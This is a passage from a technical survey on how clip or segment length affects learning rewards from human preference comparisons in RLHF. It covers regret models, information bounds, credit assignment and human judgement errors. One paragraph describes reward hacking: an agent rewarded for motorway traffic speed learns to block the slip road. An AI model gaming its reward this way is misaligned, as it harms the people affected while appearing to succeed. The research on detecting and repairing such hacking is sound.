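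A similar problem arose when Knox and colleagues first tried to train a van from their human answers. They had 1,437 answers, all about pairs in which both segments had the same number of moves before any ending. On a scale where random driving scores 0 and perfect driving scores 1, the van scored −12.7 when trained with the partial-return model and 0.999 when trained with the regret model. The researchers then collected answers about pairs in which only one segment reached an ending, or in which one ended sooner than the other, and set the reward after the end to zero. With these answers added, both methods drove almost perfectly when they had about 180 answers or more. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model drove almost perfectly more often than the partial-return model.

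Long segments of equal length have the same problem if they never reach the end of the task, so shortness alone did not cause the disaster. Short segments reach the end less often. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by removing endings. Their robots carried on after a fall, with a penalty, and the agent never received a signal that a game was over. When every run has the same length, adding a constant to each step's reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. But this approach is a poor fit for the many real tasks where the aim is to finish early.

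Short clips can also hide which behaviour is better even if people judge by partial return and never make a mistake. Suppose an agent can either stop at once, for a reward of −2, or take two ordinary steps to the goal. If each ordinary step gives −0.5, walking to the goal gives −1 in total and is the better choice. If each gives −1.5, walking gives −3 and the agent should stop. A person comparing single steps would give the same answers in both cases, because one ordinary step is always better than stopping. Only two-step segments would show the difference. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a task like this for any fixed segment length, by making the path one step longer than the segment. Random errors would help distinguish the two cases, because people would choose the ordinary step more consistently when its penalty was smaller.

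### Modelling the person's view of the future

One response is to keep the clips short and fit the reward model with regret. Knox and colleagues also tested this on 100 randomly generated delivery tasks, where each model learned from simulated answers that followed its own rule. With 30 answers, the regret model led to near-perfect driving in 83 tasks and the partial-return model in 73. With 3,000 answers, those numbers rose to 96 and 91.

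The main obstacle is computing regret. This requires V*, which depends on the reward that the learner has to find. An exact calculation would require solving the whole task again each time the fitting procedure adjusted the reward. Knox and colleagues instead prepared a set of policies in advance and used the best of them to estimate V*. That was manageable on a grid where the reward depended on six features. They report that it was slower than fitting partial returns and that the loss fluctuated during training, and they leave larger tasks to later work. One later method, contrastive preference learning, starts from the regret model but learns a policy directly from the answers, so it does not have to recompute V* as the reward changes.

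The regret model assumes that people recognise the best behaviour when they see it, which is least likely in tasks hard enough to need an agent. It also assumes that they imagine the agent continuing perfectly, though someone who has just watched a robot stumble might reasonably expect it to fall. When Knox and colleagues fitted each model to answers generated by the other, the mismatch affected the regret model more. If people follow neither model exactly, assuming the regret model could therefore lead to larger errors.

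Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people's answers fit the preference model instead of changing the model to fit the answers. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) They showed some participants the partial return or regret of each segment, trained others to judge by one of the two, and for a third group only reworded the question. Showing the numbers brought the answers close to the intended model, but it requires knowing the true reward, which would make collecting preferences unnecessary. Training worked about as well on the original task, but when participants had to apply it to a new task, their answers no longer followed one of the two models, possibly because the procedure had tired them out. Rewording the question takes the least effort, but it had significant effects only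 for some models in some settings.

Telling raters to judge only what happens in the clip is one such attempt, meant to make them judge by partial return. If they follow the instruction, the reward model's assumption becomes correct, but the learner loses the information they could have given about what happens next. In the example with the brick wall, a rater who follows the instruction picks the car that is about to crash. Training raters to judge by regret keeps whatever information they have about the future. Neither approach helps with the dropped cup, because the rater had no reason to expect the accident, so no model of the rater's foresight can recover it.

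### Showing the whole run

The alternative is to show complete runs, so that people don't have to imagine what happens next. If two complete runs start in the same state and end where no further reward is possible, V*($s_0$) is the same for both and V*($s_L$) is zero for both. In a task without chance, the difference in regret then equals the difference in total reward, so it doesn't matter which of the two models people follow.

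Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, chose whole trajectories for this reason. Their method starts from a hand-written reward function that an agent can exploit. People compare runs of the exploiting agent with runs of a reference policy, and the method learns a correction from their answers. In one example, the function rewards the average speed of motorway traffic, and the agent learns to block the slip road so that nobody can join. A two-second clip of the fast-moving traffic could easily look better than the alternative.

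Their argument is mostly about how to simulate a rater, though, because a program gave all the answers. If it had compared short segments by partial return, it would have answered in a way that, according to Knox and colleagues, people do not. Comparing them by regret would have been more realistic, but calculating regret in these tasks took too much computation. With whole trajectories, the program could add up the rewards and still answer as a person who cares about the future would. Hatgis-Kessell's group accepted that this would make credit assignment harder, and they suspect that the added difficulty caused the noise in their results.

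The runs lasted 100 steps in a small grid world, 192 in a simulation of pandemic restrictions, 300 in the traffic task and 5,760 in a task of controlling insulin for a patient with diabetes. No person had to watch them, so the experiments do not show whether people could rank such long runs reliably. Even a whole trajectory can leave out later consequences. The patient still has diabetes after step 5,760, and if a policy saved money until then by letting the patient's health worsen, some of the resulting costs would come later.

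## How much does one comparison teach the learner?

A choice between two demonstrations carries at most one bit of information, whether they last a second or an hour. One bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose a learner starts with 1,000 equally likely reward functions. Each answer can at best halve the list, so even a person who never makes a mistake has to give about ten answers to identify the right one, and longer demonstrations cannot lower that number. Letting the person also answer "equally good" raises the maximum to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits per answer.

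Most answers fall short of the ceiling. Write Y for the answer, θ for the reward function and H for uncertainty in bits. The learner then gains, on average,

$$I(Y;\theta) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid \theta) \le 1$$

The first term, H(Y), is the learner's uncertainty about the answer before the comparison. The second, H(Y | θ), is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward function θ were known. A learner that assigns 95% probability to one answer can gain at most 0.29 bits. If two clips are so alike that people choose at random, H(Y) and H(Y | θ) are both one bit, so the learner gains nothing. Very short clips often look alike, and very long ones often have a winner the learner could have predicted.

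### What length changes below the ceiling

To see how length affects the gain, suppose that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features, such as the distance a robot covers and the number of drinks it spills. The learner knows the features and has to estimate the weights w. Let x be the difference between the two segments in their summed features. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that the person prefers A is

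$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w^\top x}}, \qquad x = \sum_{t \in A} f_t - \sum_{t \in B} f_t$$

where $f_t$ lists the features of step t. Fisher information measures how precisely answers pin down the weights. Set y to 1 if the person chooses A and to 0 otherwise. The derivation takes three steps:

1. The log-likelihood of the answer is y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p).
2. A small change in w changes p by p(1 − p)x, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is (y − p)x.
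3. The Fisher information is the average of this gradient multiplied by its own transpose. The average of (y − p)² is the variance of a yes-or-no answer, p(1 − p).

The result is

$$F = p(1-p)\, x x^\top$$

The information from separate answers adds up. With many answers, the inverse of the total gives the approximate variances of the estimated weights, so more information means smaller errors.

Segment length first affects x. If A is better than B by the same amount at every step, making the segments ten times as long makes x ten times as large and xxᵀ a hundred times as large. If which segment is better changes at random from step to step, x typically grows only with the square root of the length, so xxᵀ becomes ten times as large. A feature with the same total in both segments contributes nothing to x, so the learner cannot detect a constant added to the reward of every step by comparing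 segments of equal length.

The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as a consistent lead accumulates over a longer demonstration, because the answer becomes more predictable. It is 0.25 when both answers are equally likely, 0.20 when p is 73%, 0.09 at 90% and 0.01 at 99%. When the answer is almost certain, the learner finds out that A is better but not by how much.

A task from Knox and colleagues shows how little a near-certain answer can teach, even about single steps. An agent can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a gamble that wins r or loses 10 with equal chances. The gamble is the better choice if r is above 10 and the worse one if r is below 10. A person who judges by partial return and never errs gives the same answers whether r is 9 or 11, preferring a win to playing safe and playing safe to a loss. Errors of the Bradley-Terry kind would help in principle, because the person would mistakenly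 prefer playing safe to a win once in about 8,100 comparisons if r is 9 and once in about 60,000 if r is 11. But the learner would need tens of thousands of answers to tell these rates apart. A person who judges by regret compares the decisions instead of the outcomes. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if r is 11 and −0.5 if r is 9, so with the same kind of errors, this person prefers it 62% of the time if r is 11 and 38% if r is 9. About 50 answers would usually be enough to tell which value is correct.

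The last part of the formula, xxᵀ, is a matrix of rank one, so each answer constrains the weights only in the direction of x. Any change to the weights that leaves wᵀx the same also leaves the prediction the same, so the answer provides no evidence for or against that change.

### A worked example with two features

Suppose a robot carries drinks across a room. Its two features are metres of progress and drinks spilled, and the person's true weights are 1 and −1. The person compares two runs of four steps:

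| Step | A: progress | A: spills | B: progress | B: spills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The difference in summed features is x = (2, 1), so A leads by 2 − 1 = 1 and the person prefers it with probability 73%. The information from this answer is

$$F = 0.197 \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.79 & 0.39 \\ 0.39 & 0.20 \end{pmatrix}$$

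This matrix has no inverse, so the answer cannot determine both weights, however often the person repeats it. The weights (1, −1), (2, −3) and (0, 1) all give A a lead of 1, even though (0, 1) makes progress worthless and spilling drinks good.

The learner's update from the answer is also misleading. If the learner starts from the true weights and the person picks A, the gradient is 0.27 × (2, 1). This raises the weights on both progress and spills, because A happened to contain a spill. The person liked A despite the spill, but a single verdict on four steps doesn't include that information.

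Now cut both runs in half and ask about each half separately. In the first halves, x is (1, 0) and the person prefers A with probability 73%. In the second halves, x is (1, 1), the extra metre and the spill cancel out, and the probability is 50%. The sum of the two information matrices is

$$0.197 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} + 0.25 \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 & 0.25 \\ 0.25 & 0.25 \end{pmatrix}$$

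This matrix does have an inverse. If 100 people answered both short queries, the standard errors would be about 0.23 for the weight on progress and 0.30 for the weight on spills.

The long query does not show why one run is better, but it measures A's total lead more precisely with half as many answers. If the same 100 people answered it instead, the standard error of that lead would be 0.23, compared with 0.30 from the 200 short answers.

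Real query sets contain many different pairs, so long comparisons can determine both weights if the feature differences within those pairs point in different directions. This fails when the features are correlated. If a faster robot always spills more, nearly every long pair will have an x close to a multiple of (2, 1), and further answers will add little. Short clips can separate a fast stretch from the spill that follows it.

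### Many short comparisons or a few long ones?

Assmus and colleagues claim that many short segments teach more than a few long ones of the same total length. The formula lets us check when that should be true. The table covers an example with a single feature in which A leads B by one unit at every step, a true weight of 0.1, and a person who watches 400 steps of each behaviour in total. The last column gives the approximate standard error of the estimated weight, so smaller is better.

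| Steps per clip | Answers | Probability of preferring A | Information per answer | Information in all | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 52% | 0.25 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 80 | 62% | 5.9 | 470 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 40 | 73% | 20 | 786 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 20 | 88% | 42 | 840 | 0.03 |
| 40 | 10 | 98% | 28 | 283 | 0.06 |
| 80 | 5 | 99.97% | 2 | 11 | 0.31 |

If one behaviour is steadily better than the other, the learner learns far less from 400 one-step comparisons than from 20 comparisons of 20 steps. Single steps differ so little that the person's answers are close to random. Clips of 80 steps are too long, because all five comparisons will almost certainly get the same answer.

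If the lead instead changes sides at random from step to step, the information per answer grows only in proportion to clip length. The number of answers falls in the same proportion, so the total information stays roughly constant at first. With the same weight of 0.1, the total is about 100 for one-step clips and about 40% lower for 100-step clips, so short comparisons are better here, but not by much.

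The claim therefore holds when long clips have an obvious winner or when their good and bad steps cancel out. It fails when the clips are already so short that the person can hardly see a difference. Christiano and colleagues likewise found in early work that single frames did much worse than short clips for the same number of answers. The calculation also assumes that people judge long clips as reliably as short ones and that only viewing takes time. If each query also took a fixed amount of time, longer clips would compare more favourably.

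Short segments cannot teach the learner some things, however many comparisons people make. One is the discount factor γ, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. A reward t steps into the segment is multiplied by γᵗ. A one-step segment contains only t = 0, so γ has no effect on the comparison. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of human preferences for training language models had segments of length one. They add that if people compare such segments by partial return, the choice of γ is arbitrary, even though it can change which behaviour is best.

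Their analysis of regret is more encouraging for short segments. They prove that if people answer by regret, a learner that fits a regret model to unlimited answers about every possible pair can identify the best behaviour at any fixed segment length, including one step. The regret of a single action already takes its later consequences into account, so a short segment can teach the learner about them, but only if the person has worked them out when answering.

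### One rating for a whole run, or one for each part

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, varied the number of segments per run while keeping the amount of behaviour to watch the same. They divided each run of H steps into m equal segments and gave the learner feedback at the end of each. The learner therefore received one judgement of the whole run when m = 1 and one for every step when m = H. They used ratings of single segments rather than comparisons of two, but the same formula applies if x stands for the features of the rated segment.

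They studied two kinds of feedback. Binary feedback was a thumbs up or thumbs down, and the probability of a thumbs up depended on the segment's total reward through the same logistic curve the Bradley-Terry model uses. Summed feedback was the total reward plus random noise.

For binary feedback, they proved an upper limit on the reward that their algorithm loses while it is learning, compared with behaving perfectly from the start. The limit contains the factor

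$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right)$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward a single step can have. Their experiments used runs of 100 steps and a largest reward of 0.5, which gives these values:

| Segments per run | Steps per segment | Factor in the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | about 72 billion |
| 5 | 20 | about 150 |
| 10 | 10 | about 12 |
| 20 | 5 | about 3.5 |
| 100 | 1 | about 1.3 |

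The factor comes from p(1 − p). When a segment can collect a large total, good segments almost always get a thumbs up and bad ones a thumbs down, so small improvements no longer change the rating.

Du and colleagues tested this in a simulated task with nine states and five actions. The starting state was neutral, and the others gave a reward of 0.5 or −0.5. The best action led to a good state with probability 0.9, and the other actions did so with probability 0.1. They ran 30,000 episodes for each number of segments and averaged the results over 20 repetitions. The lost reward was by far the highest when each episode had only one or a few segments, and it fell rapidly as the number of segments increased.

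The factor of 72 billion overstates the difference. A run of 100 steps can lose at most 100 points, so total losses in the experiment could not exceed three million. The paper also proves that no algorithm can avoid an exponential factor of nearly this size, but for undivided runs like these the proof applies only after more than 10²¹ episodes. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends on the task.

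Long runs also reduce the information in ratings more than in comparisons. Suppose two runs have total rewards of 40 and 39. Under the logistic formula, both would get a thumbs up almost every time, so the learner could not tell them apart. In a direct comparison, only the difference of 1 matters, so the person would prefer the better run 73% of the time. Comparisons become uninformative when one run is far better than the other, which is common early in training or when the learner pairs runs at random. Two long, good runs by similar policies can still make an informative pair.

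More segments also require more answers, and each answer adds a fixed amount of time. Du and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but their experiments hold the number of runs fixed and do not account for the extra queries.

With summed feedback, the number of segments hardly mattered. The researchers tested this over 1,000 episodes of a smaller task with three states and five actions. The lost reward stayed almost the same when they divided the runs into a few segments and fell slightly when they divided them into many. They also proved that the best achievable result does not depend on the number of segments, apart from logarithmic factors.

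In a rough calculation, if every step adds the same amount to the total plus its own independent noise, a segment of L steps has a signal proportional to L and a noise variance proportional to L. The information from one segment's total is proportional to the squared signal divided by the noise variance, which is L²/L = L. A run of H steps has H/L segments, so the information per run is proportional to H at every segment length.

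So adding up rewards over a long segment need not hurt learning much. In these experiments, the harm came from reducing the total to a yes or no. That conclusion rests on a task with 15 combinations of state and action, where the learner could use least squares to fit the step rewards to many totals at once. The problem is harder for a deep neural network that has to score thousands of different situations.

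### Step scores that no answer has checked

Comparing two 64-step segments gives the learner information only about the difference between their total scores, where each total is the sum of 64 step scores. Shifting some of the score from one step to another within a segment changes neither the model's predictions nor its loss, but ordinary reinforcement learning then uses those scores one step at a time.

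Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, argue that this mismatch is a main cause of poor credit assignment. The model learns to rank segments, but during training of the agent it has to judge single steps, which is a different task. Their remedy is to use the model only for segments there as well. The method has three stages:

1. It fits an advantage function to the comparisons. The advantage of an action is its regret with the sign reversed, so the best action has an advantage of zero and worse ones are negative.
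2. It adds up the advantages in each recorded segment and gives the segment a weight that increases exponentially with this sum.
3. It trains the agent to imitate the recorded actions, and every action in a segment counts with the weight of the whole segment.

The researchers tested this on ten simulated tasks for a robot arm, such as opening a door or pressing a button. They took recorded behaviour from four policies, ranging from poor to good, and an expert policy supplied the preferences. They compared whole-segment weights with weights computed for each step from the same kind of advantage function. This function was either a simple neural network that processes one step at a time or a transformer, which can also use the rest of the segment. The table shows how often the trained agents completed their tasks.

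| Comparisons | Network | Whole-segment weights | Single-step weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Simple | 51% | 40% |
| 50 | Transformer | 52% | 44% |
| 500 | Simple | 78% | 67% |
| 500 | Transformer | 78% | 63% |

Taranovic and colleagues also varied the segment length. They kept the number of different segments at 1,000 but used more comparisons for shorter segments (10,000 at 64 steps, 20,000 at 32 steps, and so on), so that the total number of steps compared stayed about the same. The two methods are identical when segments are one step long. With single-step weights, performance dropped sharply as segments got longer, mostly between one step and about 16, and then stayed low. Performance was much more stable with whole-segment weights.

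Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing many short comparisons against a few long ones for the same amount of viewing. It suggests that short segments help a great deal when the learner uses its scores to act on single steps, but much less when it uses them to act on whole segments. However, the 1,000 segments covered less behaviour when they were shorter, and a program gave the answers, so one-step comparisons were no harder to judge than long ones. According to the paper, segments that short are not enough for a person to judge reliably.

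In another test, they trained the transformer once, on 500 comparisons of 64-step segments, and changed only how many steps of advantages they added up when training the agent. The success rate was 78.2% with 64 steps, 75.8% with 32, 69.9% with 16 and 64.3% with 8. The model's sums became less reliable as their length moved further from the 64 steps it was trained on.

Whole-segment weights mostly avoid the problem of credit assignment. If a segment contains 63 good steps and one in which the agent drops a cup, the agent learns to imitate all 64 with the same weight. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less effective when a segment mixes good and bad actions, and they expect single-step weights to do better in that case. Their data suited whole-segment weights because each segment came from a single policy and was fairly even in quality. They also measured how well each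 trained policy reproduced the expert's ranking of behaviour. The rank correlation was low for both methods, at 0.22 with whole-segment weights and 0.05 with single-step weights, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

Ten people who were not authors also compared 50 pairs for each of two tasks. Agents trained on their answers with whole-segment weights opened the door in 82% to 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for the best competing method. On the button task, the lead was one or two percentage points, well within the margin of error.

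### Averaging the signal over more steps

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, tested more directly the effect of spreading a judgement over many steps. They used simulated robots in runs of up to 2,048 steps. Their method scores each step by how much better it is than steps sampled from the agent's current behaviour. An earlier method, self-play preference optimization, receives a preference signal only at the end of a run, which amounts to giving every step the average score for the whole run.

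The researchers built versions in between by averaging the signal over a chosen number of steps, called the comparison horizon. In most of the simulated environments, performance fell as the horizon grew. They show this only in learning curves, without summary figures, so the size of the effect is hard to state. When they compared the two original methods on 11 standard tasks, the version of their method they tested learned significantly faster on seven and significantly more slowly on one.

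The drop in performance comes from averaging, which gives a good step and a bad step the same credit if they fall within the same horizon. It cannot come from human error, because a program calculated the signal, or from the one-bit ceiling, because the signal was a number rather than a choice between two options.

This seems to contradict the finding by Du and colleagues that summed feedback works about as well for long segments as for short ones, but the learners used the totals differently. In the small task, the learner solved for the step rewards that best fit all the totals together. If two runs are similar except that one contains a spill, the difference between their totals gives the penalty for the spill. In the simulated robot experiments, the learner applied each average directly to the steps it covered. Long segments do less harm when the learner can compare many of them with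 different mixtures of steps.

### Recovering the decisive fragment

Sometimes a person's answer depends on one fragment of a run. If the learner could find that fragment by itself, people could judge whole runs and the learner would still reward the right steps.

Multiple-instance learning deals with problems of this form. The training data are grouped into bags of instances, and only the bags have labels. The program has to learn how the instances in a bag produce its label. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) treated a trajectory as a bag, its steps as instances, and its total reward as the label.

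In a harder version of the problem, the reward for a step depends on what happened earlier. In one task, an agent moves around a plane and earns rewards in a treasure zone, but only if it has picked up a key first. The learner sees the agent's position at each step and the total reward at the end, but is not told that there is a key. In another task, a spacecraft has to land, stay on the pad for 50 steps, take off again and hover. Runs lasted up to 100 steps in the key task and 500 in the landing task.

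The researchers compared four neural networks. The first scored each step on its own and added up the scores. The other three had a memory that carried information from step to step. The second network predicted only the total, and the researchers calculated step rewards afterwards from how its prediction changed during the run. The third and fourth predicted a reward at every step and learned from the sum. The fourth also passed the current step directly to the part of the network that predicts the reward, so its memory only had to store the past.

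In the key task, their average squared errors were as follows:

| Network | Error in the total | Error per step |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7.76 | 0.011 |
| Memory, predicts the total | 0.36 | 0.010 |
| Memory, predicts each step | 0.49 | 0.002 |
| Memory and current step, predicts each step | 0.39 | 0.001 |

The network that predicted the totals best was hardly better at scoring individual steps than the one without a memory. Good predictions for whole runs therefore don't prove that a reward model has identified the decisive steps. How the model produces its predictions also matters, because many sets of step rewards add up to the right total.

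Agents trained with the last network in the table came closest to matching agents that had access to the true reward and the hidden information, such as whether they held the key, and outperformed them in two of the five tasks. In the landing task, only agents trained with this network reliably learned to hover, the part that depends on remembering how long the craft has been on the pad.

These results show that a learner can recover step rewards from judgements of whole runs under favourable conditions, mainly because each label was a number, which can carry far more than one bit. Early and colleagues used a program to produce the labels and did not test people or comparisons. They simulated mistakes by swapping labels between trajectories. On nearly every measure, their best network did better than the network without a memory did on perfect labels, until at least 30% of the best network's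 labels were swapped. A person estimating the total reward of a 500-step run could easily make larger mistakes than that.

Taranovic and colleagues tested a similar approach, Preference Transformer, which uses the context of a segment to score its steps and learns from one-bit answers. With 500 comparisons, its agents completed 73.5% of the robot-arm tasks on average, compared with 70.7% for a more conventional method that acts on single-step scores and 78% for whole-segment weights. With 50 comparisons, the figures were 50%, 49% and 51 to 52%, respectively. Using the context helped a little with 500 one-bit answers but made almost no difference with only 50.

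## Why do people misjudge long demonstrations?

Programs gave most of the answers in the experiments on credit assignment, and programs don't forget or get bored as people do. People make mistakes even with very short clips. Ibarz and colleagues put their raters' error rate at 5 to 10% for clips of under two seconds. Akrour and colleagues wrote in 2014 that long demonstrations increase ranking noise, but they did not say which kind of error they meant, and some kinds increase with length while others decrease.

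| Cause of the error | Likely effect of longer demonstrations |
|---|---|
| The person forgets the first demonstration while watching the second | Worse |
| The most striking moment and the ending count for too much | Worse, because more of the behaviour falls outside them |
| Attention lapses | Worse, once a single demonstration is long enough to tire people |
| Fatigue builds up over a session | Depends mostly on the length of the session |
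| The two demonstrations show different subtasks | Better, if both show the whole task |
| The difference is too small to see, or context is missing | Better, at least at first |

### What people remember of an episode

If two one-minute clips play one after the other, the person has to remember the start of the first for two minutes before answering. In experiments by Akrour's group, the expert had to remember the best run so far, which could have been several runs earlier. The human-subject study in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) let participants rewatch either clip as often as they liked. Rewatching is a quick remedy for clips of a few seconds, but replaying two ten-minute runs adds 20 minutes to the labelling time.

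What people do remember is also distorted. According to the peak-end rule, people judge a past episode mainly by its most intense moment and its ending. A related finding, duration neglect, is that the episode's length has little effect on their judgement.

In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 men hold one hand in painfully cold water at 14 °C for 60 seconds. In another trial, the men held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the water warmed by about one degree. The longer trial contained all the pain of the shorter one, plus more. When the men had to choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 (69%) chose the longer one.

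In *Duration Neglect in Retrospective Evaluations of Affective Episodes*, Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) had people judge film clips, which is closer to a rater's job. In the first study, 32 people watched pleasant and unpleasant clips of different lengths, rated their feelings from moment to moment, and gave an overall judgement after each clip. In the second, 96 people ranked the same clips by how much pleasure or discomfort each had contributed. Some knew in advance that they would rank the clips, while others were asked unexpectedly and ranked them from memory. Duration had only small effects, which were even smaller when people ranked from memory.

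These results apply only partly to judging agents. The participants reported their own pain or pleasure, while a rater assesses an agent's performance against a stated goal. Raters also know beforehand that they must choose, which helped a little in the film study. Neglecting the length of a clip does no harm when both clips in a query are equally long, as they usually are. Neglecting how long a fault lasts within a clip could do harm, because a robot that limps for 40 seconds may seem no worse than one that limps for 10.

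The peak-end rule could reverse a ranking. Suppose that each spilled drink scores −1 and everything else scores zero. Robot A spills one drink in the last second of its run. Robot B spills three, one at a time, in the middle. The totals are −1 and −3, so A is better. A person who averages the worst moment and the final moment scores A at −1 and B at −0.5, and picks B.

The harm from overweighting the final second depends on where the demonstration ends. A randomly cut clip can end anywhere in the task, so the bias favours different parts in different queries, and much of the error may average out. Whole runs always end with the same part of the task. If a delivery robot always finishes by parking, raters who overweight the ending will consistently reward good parking and undervalue careful driving, and adding more raters won't help.

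### Attention and fatigue

Mackworth's *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948) describes the classic experiment on sustained viewing. For two hours, men watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small, regular jumps. They had to press a key whenever it made a double jump, which happened a dozen times every half hour at irregular intervals. They missed roughly one double jump in six during the first half hour and about one in four after that.

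A one-second mistake in a ten-minute run resembles the double jump because it is brief and rare and comes without warning. But most agent behaviour is more varied than a pointer moving around a dial, and many mistakes leave visible traces, such as a cup on the floor. Mackworth's result also concerns half-hour periods, so it gives little reason to expect worse attention in a 20-second clip than in a two-second one. It does suggest that people will miss things in runs that last an hour.

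Raters who see only short clips can also get tired. Sessions in the human-subject study that allowed free rewatching lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, and Mackworth's watchers had begun to miss more signals well before that. But short clips require an answer every few seconds, which may keep people alert.

Boredom is a separate problem, because a bored person can see the difference between demonstrations and not care. In their slides *Robotic modelling of the teacher's values and mistakes*, Sebag, Akrour and Schoenauer (2013) say that watching the robot is boring when the demonstrations are long. In their workshop paper, Akrour and colleagues attribute noise in preferences to the expert's "mistakes or disinterest".

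### Pairs with no clear ranking

Some pairs of clips are hard to rank even for someone who remembers everything in them. For example, one clip may show a robot competently walking up to a door and the other a robot competently turning the handle. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) suspect that such pairs are one reason an earlier method of learning from rankings did badly on long Atari games like Montezuma's Revenge.

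Two short clips often show different stages of a task. If a task has four stages of equal length and each clip is much shorter than a stage, two random clips show the same stage only a quarter of the time. Somewhat longer clips don't solve the problem, because one may show the first two stages and the other the last two. Complete attempts avoid it because both cover the whole task.

Crowley and colleagues therefore compare complete runs of equal length. They tested this on capture-the-flag, in which teams of boats attack and defend, and dropped most of the frames from each run to save computation. They don't object to short clips of repetitive behaviour, such as a simulated robot's stride, because a fragment can show the whole behaviour many times. Their experiments don't test how well people judge complete runs, because a program ranked the boats' runs. It inserted random choices into the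 runs, ranked runs with more of them lower, and then dropped pairs whose ranking contradicted the game's score.

The alternative is to keep the clips short and pair only those from the same stage, as *STAIR* does. In one test, the researchers themselves judged whether the two-second clips in each pair showed the same stage, without knowing which algorithm had chosen the pair.

A person may also have a good reason to disagree with the programmed reward. In the user study for *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared segments whose total reward appeared above the animation. In some comparisons, most still chose the segment with the lower total because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A researcher who measures ranking noise as disagreement with the programmed reward will count such answers as errors.

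### When longer clips make judgements more accurate

Longer clips can show differences that aren't visible in shorter ones. In the user study for *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, people rated clips of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers allowed up to 200 steps per clip because 50 were too few to assess the behaviour adequately. Some clips were shorter because the robot had failed early, so a clip's length was a clue to how well the robot had done. That may have made the longer format look easier to judge than it would be if all the clips were the same length.

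A simple model shows why accuracy should rise at first. Suppose A is better than B by d at every step, and the person's impression of this lead contains an independent random error of size s at each step. After L steps, the lead adds up to dL, but the errors partly cancel and add up to only s√L. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the probability of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d\sqrt{L}}{s}\right)$$

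where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If d is a fifth of s, the person is right 58% of the time after one step, 84% after 25 and 98% after 100. Forgetting and lapses of attention work against this. Once the sums are clear enough, further steps can add only more opportunities to forget.

Longer segments also leave people less to guess. Assmus and colleagues assume that people judge a segment partly by what they expect to happen next, and that they misjudge this because they don't fully understand the agent or its environment. In their analysis, this error matters less as the segment grows, because what happens after the segment is further away and counts for less. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an error about the state at the end of the segment has 99% of its full weight if the segment is one step long, 61% if it is 50 steps and 13% if it is 200. Their formula leaves out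 forgetting and boredom, so it captures only the benefit of length to the person's judgement.

Knox and colleagues came close to testing how accuracy changes with segment length. They created sets of preferences for segments of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 10 and 20 steps and measured how well an agent performed after learning from each set. Longer segments helped a great deal in one comparison, less in others and not at all in one. But the preferences came from formulas, so the experiment didn't measure human mistakes. In the human tests for *S-EPOA* (2024), people compared 1.5-second clips, with 60 queries for each size of the gap in true reward. These tests can show how errors depend on that gap, but not how they depend on clip length.

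No published study appears to have measured how often people misjudge agent behaviour at different clip lengths. The claim that long demonstrations are noisier rests on psychology experiments about other tasks and on researchers' experience. It is plausible for runs of many minutes, but for clips of 1 to 60 seconds the evidence doesn't settle whether errors rise or fall with length.

### Simulated teachers

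Without such measurements, researchers have had to assume an error rate. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, regardless of clip length. Their formula also gives every moment in a clip equal weight, though they noted that a model could instead discount some moments, or infer from people's answers how they discount them.

Assuming a fixed error rate can distort a reward model's scores if people make more errors on long clips. Suppose run A is far better than run B, but people choose it only 80% of the time because their attention lapses. If the formula assumes that 10% of answers are random, it gives 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.83 = 0.80, which corresponds to a score difference of only 1.6. The lapses therefore make the two runs look closer in quality than they are.

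Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark around more varied mistakes. Their simulated teachers know the true reward and answer according to it, except for one fault each. In the stochastic and short-sighted teachers, a segment of H steps has the score

$$\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r_t$$

and the probability of each choice follows from the Bradley-Terry model. The number β sets how reliably the teacher picks the higher score. The factor γ, if it is below 1, gives less weight to earlier steps. The last column of the table follows from the formulas and assumes that rewards are positive and that one segment keeps its lead throughout.

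| Teacher | Rule | Effect of longer segments |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic | β = 1, so close pairs get nearly random answers | Fewer errors |
| Mistaken | Reverses 10% of its answers | No change |
| Short-sighted | γ = 0.9, with no other errors | Ignores a larger share of the segment |
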